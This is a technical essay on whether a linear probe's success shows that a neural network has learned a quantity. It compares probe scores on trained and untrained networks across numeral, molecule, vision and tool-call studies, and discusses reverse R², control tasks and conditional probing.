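Random weights usually keep all of the input's information, sometimes in a form that a linear probe can read. Let x be the one-hot digits of a number from 0 to 999, with 30 coordinates, and suppose an untrained layer multiplies x by a random matrix W with 4,096 rows to give the activation h = Wx. The 30 columns of W are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a matrix W⁺ for which x = W⁺h. The number is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, so it is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. A linear probe can therefore read it exactly, and the same 28 training numbers are enough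 to determine the readout.

In a transformer with one token per digit, attention has to combine the digits. Untrained attention spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens so far. Suppose it is exactly even, the text contains only the number, and we ignore the rest of each layer. After one layer, the activation at the last digit of 472 contains that digit and the average of all three, so 472 and 742 give the same activation. The next layer averages the averages from each position, which gives the three digits weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The activation now depends on the order of the digits, and a linear probe could in principle separate all three.

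None of this applies if each number has its own token. Token embeddings are random vectors before training, so the untrained baseline is the same as the random-vector baseline, and a probe fails on every held-out integer.

### Why wide random networks make smooth quantities readable

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a more general reason for a probe to succeed on an untrained network. Think of each coordinate of the activation as a random feature ψ(x; ω), a function of the input x whose parameters ω are random. Many smooth quantities z can be written as a weighted average over all possible features:

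z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

Here β(ω) is the weight of each feature. A network with d random features contains a sample of them, and the corresponding sample average is a linear readout:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) × [β(ω₁) ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(x; ω_d)]

Like any sample average, it gets closer to the true average as the sample grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout has an error of ε or less whenever

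d ≥ K²R²/(εδ)

With several quantities, the required number of features is multiplied by the number of quantities. The constant R is larger for quantities that change abruptly with the input.

The bound requires far more features for exact values than for a high R². Suppose we scale the integers from 0 to 999 to a variance of 1 and take K = 1, R = 2 and δ = 0.05. For an R² of 0.99, ε is 0.01, and 8,000 features are enough. For 95% of the integers to round correctly, the RMSE has to be about 0.26 in the original units, and the bound requires about 100 million features. A real network may need far fewer, as the random matrix applied to one-hot digits does, but the general theorem gives no reason to expect exact values from an untrained network of ordinary size. The theorem also shows only that a good readout exists, and a probe still has to find it from limited data.

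Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation. They drew two quantities at random between −1 and 1, turned them into 256 random cosine waves, and passed the waves through an untrained two-layer ReLU network. A linear probe's R² rose with the network's width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. From that width on, the probe did as well on the untrained network as on one trained to output the two quantities.

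### Character networks and word vectors

Wallace and colleagues included several baselines when they tested whether a probe could read a number's value from its embedding. The table gives the RMSE of their three-layer probe for the integers from 0 to 9,999. A CNN (convolutional network) applies the same small filters at every position in the numeral, and an LSTM reads the characters in order.

| Input to the probe | What the network learned from | RMSE |
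|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Nothing | 2,882.62 |
| BERT | Text | 431.78 |
| Untrained character LSTM | Nothing | 210.34 |
| ELMo | Text | 62.20 |
| Untrained character CNN | Nothing | 44.40 |
| Character CNN from NAQANet | Reading-comprehension questions | 35.39 |
| Character CNN trained with the probe | The numbers' values | 11.57 |

The integers in this range have a standard deviation of 2,887, so the probe does no better on random vectors than it would by always guessing the mean. BERT's error is 85% lower than that baseline but nearly ten times that of the untrained CNN, so how good BERT looks depends on the comparison. None of the four embeddings learned from text beat the untrained CNN on this range.

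The untrained CNN's error corresponds to an R² of 0.9998, but if the errors were Gaussian, fewer than 1% of the predictions would round to the right integer. A probe can therefore reach an R² that many papers would present as strong evidence of accurate storage even when the network is untrained.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the CNN's success to its architecture, but the way they prepare the input also helps. They pad short numerals on the left, so the last digit is always in the units position. They found that padding on the right, which lines up the tens digit of 11 with the hundreds digit of 110, made the networks worse at generalising to new numbers.

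ELMo has further layers above its character convolutions, and the experiment did not include a version of ELMo with random weights. Comparing ELMo with the untrained CNN therefore does not show that training made ELMo worse at representing numbers. The three character CNNs are a closer comparison, although NAQANet's may differ in its details. Training to answer questions about passages reduced the error from 44.40 to 35.39, and training directly on the values reduced it to 11.57.

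Word2Vec stores a separate vector for each word, so its untrained counterpart is a set of random vectors. Trained Word2Vec has an RMSE of 333.47, more than seven times that of the untrained CNN, but random vectors have an RMSE of 2,882.62, and nearly all of the improvement must come from training. Word2Vec is therefore better evidence than ELMo that a model can learn about magnitude from text, even though its embeddings give less accurate values than ELMo's.

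### Drug-likeness before and after training

The comparison is cleaner when the trained and untrained networks have the same architecture. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) compared trained and untrained versions of SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions and ingredients one step at a time. Its training rewarded molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which is calculated from a molecule's structure. The researchers fitted linear probes to the trained network's activations for 32,054 molecules, then repeated the procedure with random weights.

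The probe predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the untrained one. For all eleven properties tested, the untrained network's R² was within 0.036 of the trained network's, and for molecular size it was slightly higher. The drug-likeness scores are far below 1, so their similarity can't be explained by both probes reaching the maximum.

The same probes passed a shuffled-label test by performing at chance. That test rules out memorisation, but it can't distinguish information the network learned from information already in the input. Each property here follows from the input by a fixed calculation, as the value of a numeral does. A probe fitted to simple counts and chemical fingerprints, with no network, predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.612.

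That ranking depended on the test data. When A S and colleagues tested the probes only on molecules whose core structures were missing from the training data, the score without a network fell to 0.568, while the trained network's score changed by only 0.001. They did not run the untrained network on this harder split, so the results don't show whether training made the difference. They also used only one random initialisation, although testing more is unlikely to make a difference of 0.005 important.

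SynFlowNet generates drug-like molecules and the untrained version can't, so it did learn something in training. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are insensitive to what the network learned.

### Predicting activations from the quantity

If a linear probe gets the same score on both networks, a regression in the opposite direction may still separate them. Kutluozen and colleagues predict the activation from the quantity, and measure how much of the activation's variance the prediction accounts for. Write the activation as f(x) = A·z(x) + μ + r(x), where z contains the quantities, A and μ are fitted constants, and r is whatever a linear function of z can't predict. The reverse R² is then

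reverse R² = variance of A·z / (variance of A·z + variance of r)

with both variances added up over all coordinates of the activation. Suppose one coordinate equals the quantity exactly and has a variance of 1, and 99 other coordinates have the same variance but no correlation with the quantity. An ordinary linear probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.01.

In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues compared the untrained network with two trained ones. Both learned to report the two quantities through a linear readout, one with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and one without. These are the results at a width of 1,024:

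| Network | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² | Probe R² outside its training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.89 |

Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to matter. Reading a quantity from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalizing the weights pushes the quantity's variance up. The two trained networks have the same probe score, so a high reverse R² depends on how a network was trained as well as whether it was trained.

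The last column gives results for a probe fitted to points within 0.8 of the centre of the square and tested on points farther out. The untrained network did much worse than the trained ones at small widths, but the gap narrowed as the width grew. The trained networks had an advantage because they had learned to make the quantities linearly readable over the whole square, which included the test points that the probe had not been fitted to.

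A low reverse R² shows that the quantity does not dominate the activations, but reverse R² is a poor measure of exactness. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low score. Some of the idealised codes for 0 to 999 show how misleading the score can be. In the table, the ten vectors for the bins 100 wide are evenly spaced along a line.

| Code | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² | Determines every integer |
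|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One-hot digits | 1 | 0.04 | Yes |
| One circle, period 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Bins 100 wide, along a line | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

In the simulation, the one-hot digits score lower than the untrained network because they vary in 27 directions, and the value accounts for only one of them.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied their tests to vision models, using cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. A linear probe predicted 12 position coordinates from the activations. For DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, the average R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights.

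The probe's ridge penalty caused more than half of that gap. The untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones', so the same penalty shrank their readouts much more. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 for the trained networks and 0.66 for the untrained ones. An untrained baseline is fair only if the researcher tunes the probe for it separately.

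The reverse R² was 0.19 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. The highest possible score was below 1, because 12 quantities can't explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components contain. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of this maximum and the untrained one 5%. After the top 12 components were rescaled to equal variance, the positions explained 26% of their variance in the trained model and 3% in the untrained one.

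A probe fitted to scenes in one drawing style was tested on scenes in the other. Its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.65 on average for the trained model and 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model's R² on the new style was nevertheless −58.8, because the activations had a different scale. Rescaling the probe's output on half of the new scenes raised R² to 0.16 for transfer in one direction between the styles and 0.31 in the other. In a further test on drawings of faces, a probe was fitted to a limited range of face sizes and tested outside that range. R² was 0.96 for the trained model and 0.20 for the untrained one, but both failed completely on skin hue.

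These differences did not appear everywhere. Probes read the cartoon positions slightly better from an untrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional model, than from a trained one (0.95 against 0.93), and the readings from the untrained network also transferred better between styles. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of one object against a plain background, probes scored 0.96 on DINOv3-B/16 both with and without training, but the reverse R² was 0.11 with training and 0.67 without. Simple properties such as scale and colour account for most of the pixel variation in these pictures, so the raw pixels already have a reverse R² of 0.84, and an untrained network whose activations stay close to its input also scores high.

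Within the DINOv3 family, the probe's R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Evidently, a quantity can become easier to read from a network's activations while accounting for a smaller share of them.

### Random and shuffled targets

A flexible probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

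For numbers, a researcher could assign each integer a random target and keep it the same in every sentence, so that 472 always has the target 613. If the test sentences contain integers from the training data, a probe with enough weights can do well on this task by memorising the targets, and its success on the real values may also come from memory. If the researcher holds out whole integers, no probe can work out their random targets. Every probe will then score at chance on the control task, so the score will not show how much a probe can memorise.

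As a different control, Zhu and colleagues trained the same probes to predict random numbers. They drew a new one for each addition question, with as many digits as the two numbers in the question, so a probe can't memorise these targets by value. The probes did consistently better on the real numbers, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the values.

Matching the number of digits is a good choice of control, since length alone gives an R² of about 0.99 on the paper's data. The gap between the probe and this control shows that the activations contain more information about the number than its length. But a readout given only the length has a mean squared error of about 0.72 on the base-2 logarithm, while one also given the leading digit has an error of about 0.017, which is more than 40 times smaller. A large gap over this control is therefore compatible with activations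 that contain only the length and the leading digit.

The control also leaves open whether the probe's success depends on training. The digits are in the input, so a probe on an untrained transformer might also do better than one trained to predict a random number. Zhu and colleagues did not test an untrained transformer, but their data include a useful negative check. When they probed for the second number at positions before it appeared in the question, the probe did about as well as on the random number. At those positions the network has no information about the second number except its length, which is the same as the first number's.

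The probes of Kadlčík and colleagues had zero accuracy on Gaussian vectors, which also serve as an untrained baseline for token embeddings. The probes did equally badly on a random permutation of the real embeddings. This check is more demanding because the permutation keeps every feature of the embeddings, including their directions, clusters and unequal variances, and breaks only the link between each embedding and its number. A probe that exploited a general property of the embeddings would have passed the Gaussian check but might have failed this one. Together the checks are strong evidence that training put the values into these embeddings, because a single token gives the network no digits to copy.

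Passing a control task doesn't show that a probe reads the intended quantity. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control model for how much of its current task remained. Multilayer probes of every size they tried did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, and a linear probe reached an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, so that the robot was no longer making progress on its assigned task, the linear probe's output stayed almost the same, probably because the probe relied on the camera images alone.

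As an intermediate baseline, Bhardwaj and colleagues also probed the vision-language model from which the robot model was built, before any training on robot data. They could already read progress from it, but much less accurately than after large-scale robot training. Further training on the specific tasks did little to improve accuracy. Probing a series of checkpoints like this can show at which stage of training a quantity becomes easier to read, which probing a single untrained network can't.

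### What activations add to a baseline

When a baseline already predicts part of the quantity, comparing two separate probes can be misleading, since both may rely on the same information. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others proposed in 2021, combines them. The researcher fits one probe to the baseline features B and another to B together with the activations H:

contribution of the activations = score(B and H) − score(B)

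In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-32B while it handled customer-service requests by calling software tools. For each pair of calls, a linear probe predicted whether the output of the earlier call supplied an input to the later one. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random pair with such a link above a random pair without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

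| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls only | 0.792 |
| Positions and trained activations | 0.869 |
| Positions and untrained activations | 0.738 |

With shuffled labels, the probe scored 0.491 on average. Compared with that control, the trained activations seem to contribute 0.378, but most of this can be obtained from the order of the calls. Conditional probing reduces the contribution to 0.077. A stronger baseline, which also included the tools' names and overlaps in the text, scored 0.830 and reduced the contribution to 0.039.

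Adding the untrained activations to the positions lowered the probe's score, probably because the probe fitted noise: the activations added 10,240 coordinates, and there were only 1,129 pairs of calls. They cannot have removed information, because the probe still had the positions and could have ignored everything else. Sun and Kazakov attribute the whole 0.131 difference between 0.869 and 0.738 to training. Part of it may come from overfitting to the untrained activations, so 0.077 is a safer estimate of what the trained activations add to position.

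Conditional probing is more useful when the baseline leaves out some information about the number. A linear probe on a numeral's one-hot digits already recovers every integer from 0 to 999, so with digits as the baseline, the activations would add nothing even if the network stored the value perfectly. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the numeral's length and leading digit would be good baseline features, and any further improvement would have to come from finer information about the number.

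An untrained network is also a useful baseline when the input does not determine the quantity. The letters of a person's name only weakly predict their year of birth, so Emneby and colleagues' probe should perform poorly on an untrained Llama-2-7B. If the trained model's activations predict birth years much better than the letters do, the extra information must come from training.

### Whether an untrained network is too generous a baseline

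An untrained network may be the wrong baseline. A linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from an untrained network that is wide enough, so a researcher who counts only the improvement over this baseline may conclude that trained networks learn nothing. For example, SynFlowNet learned to design molecules, but its training had no visible effect on the probe results.

In a similar case from *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025), a recurrent network learned to predict a Flappy Bird player's next observation from measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. Linear probes then recovered features such as the bird's height and speed no better than they did from an untrained network, so learning to predict had not made these features more linearly readable. Adding the error of a linear probe for some of the features to the training objective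 made both those features and others easier to read, and it improved the network's predictions.

The objection is stronger when both scores are near the maximum. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the trained and untrained networks both have an R² of 1.00, so training could not have raised the score. A researcher may be able to separate the two networks by comparing exact-match accuracy, adding noise to the activations, reducing the number of training examples, or testing the probe outside its training range, where the untrained network's R² fell to 0.89.

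In other cases the untrained baseline is low. With the fixed ridge penalty, probes read the positions of the small animals in the cartoon scenes with an R² of 0.87 from the trained vision model and 0.17 from the untrained one. For integers with their own tokens, the untrained accuracy is zero. The height of the baseline depends on what the input contains and how the architecture passes it on, and a researcher has to subtract these contributions before crediting training.

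A tie with an untrained network is sometimes taken as evidence that the trained network doesn't store the quantity. The argument would run as follows:

1. A probe recovers the value from the trained network's activations.
2. The same probe recovers it equally well from an untrained network.
3. Therefore the trained network does not store the value.

A trained network can still store a value exactly when a probe reads that value equally well from an untrained network, because none of the three meanings of exact storage depends on how the network got its weights. The untrained layer that multiplies one-hot digits by a random matrix satisfies all three for the integers from 0 to 999: different values have different activations, a linear readout recovers each one, and a single rule with far fewer parameters than values covers the whole range. The tie does undermine the claim that the trained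 network learned to represent the value, since the probe would have found it without training.
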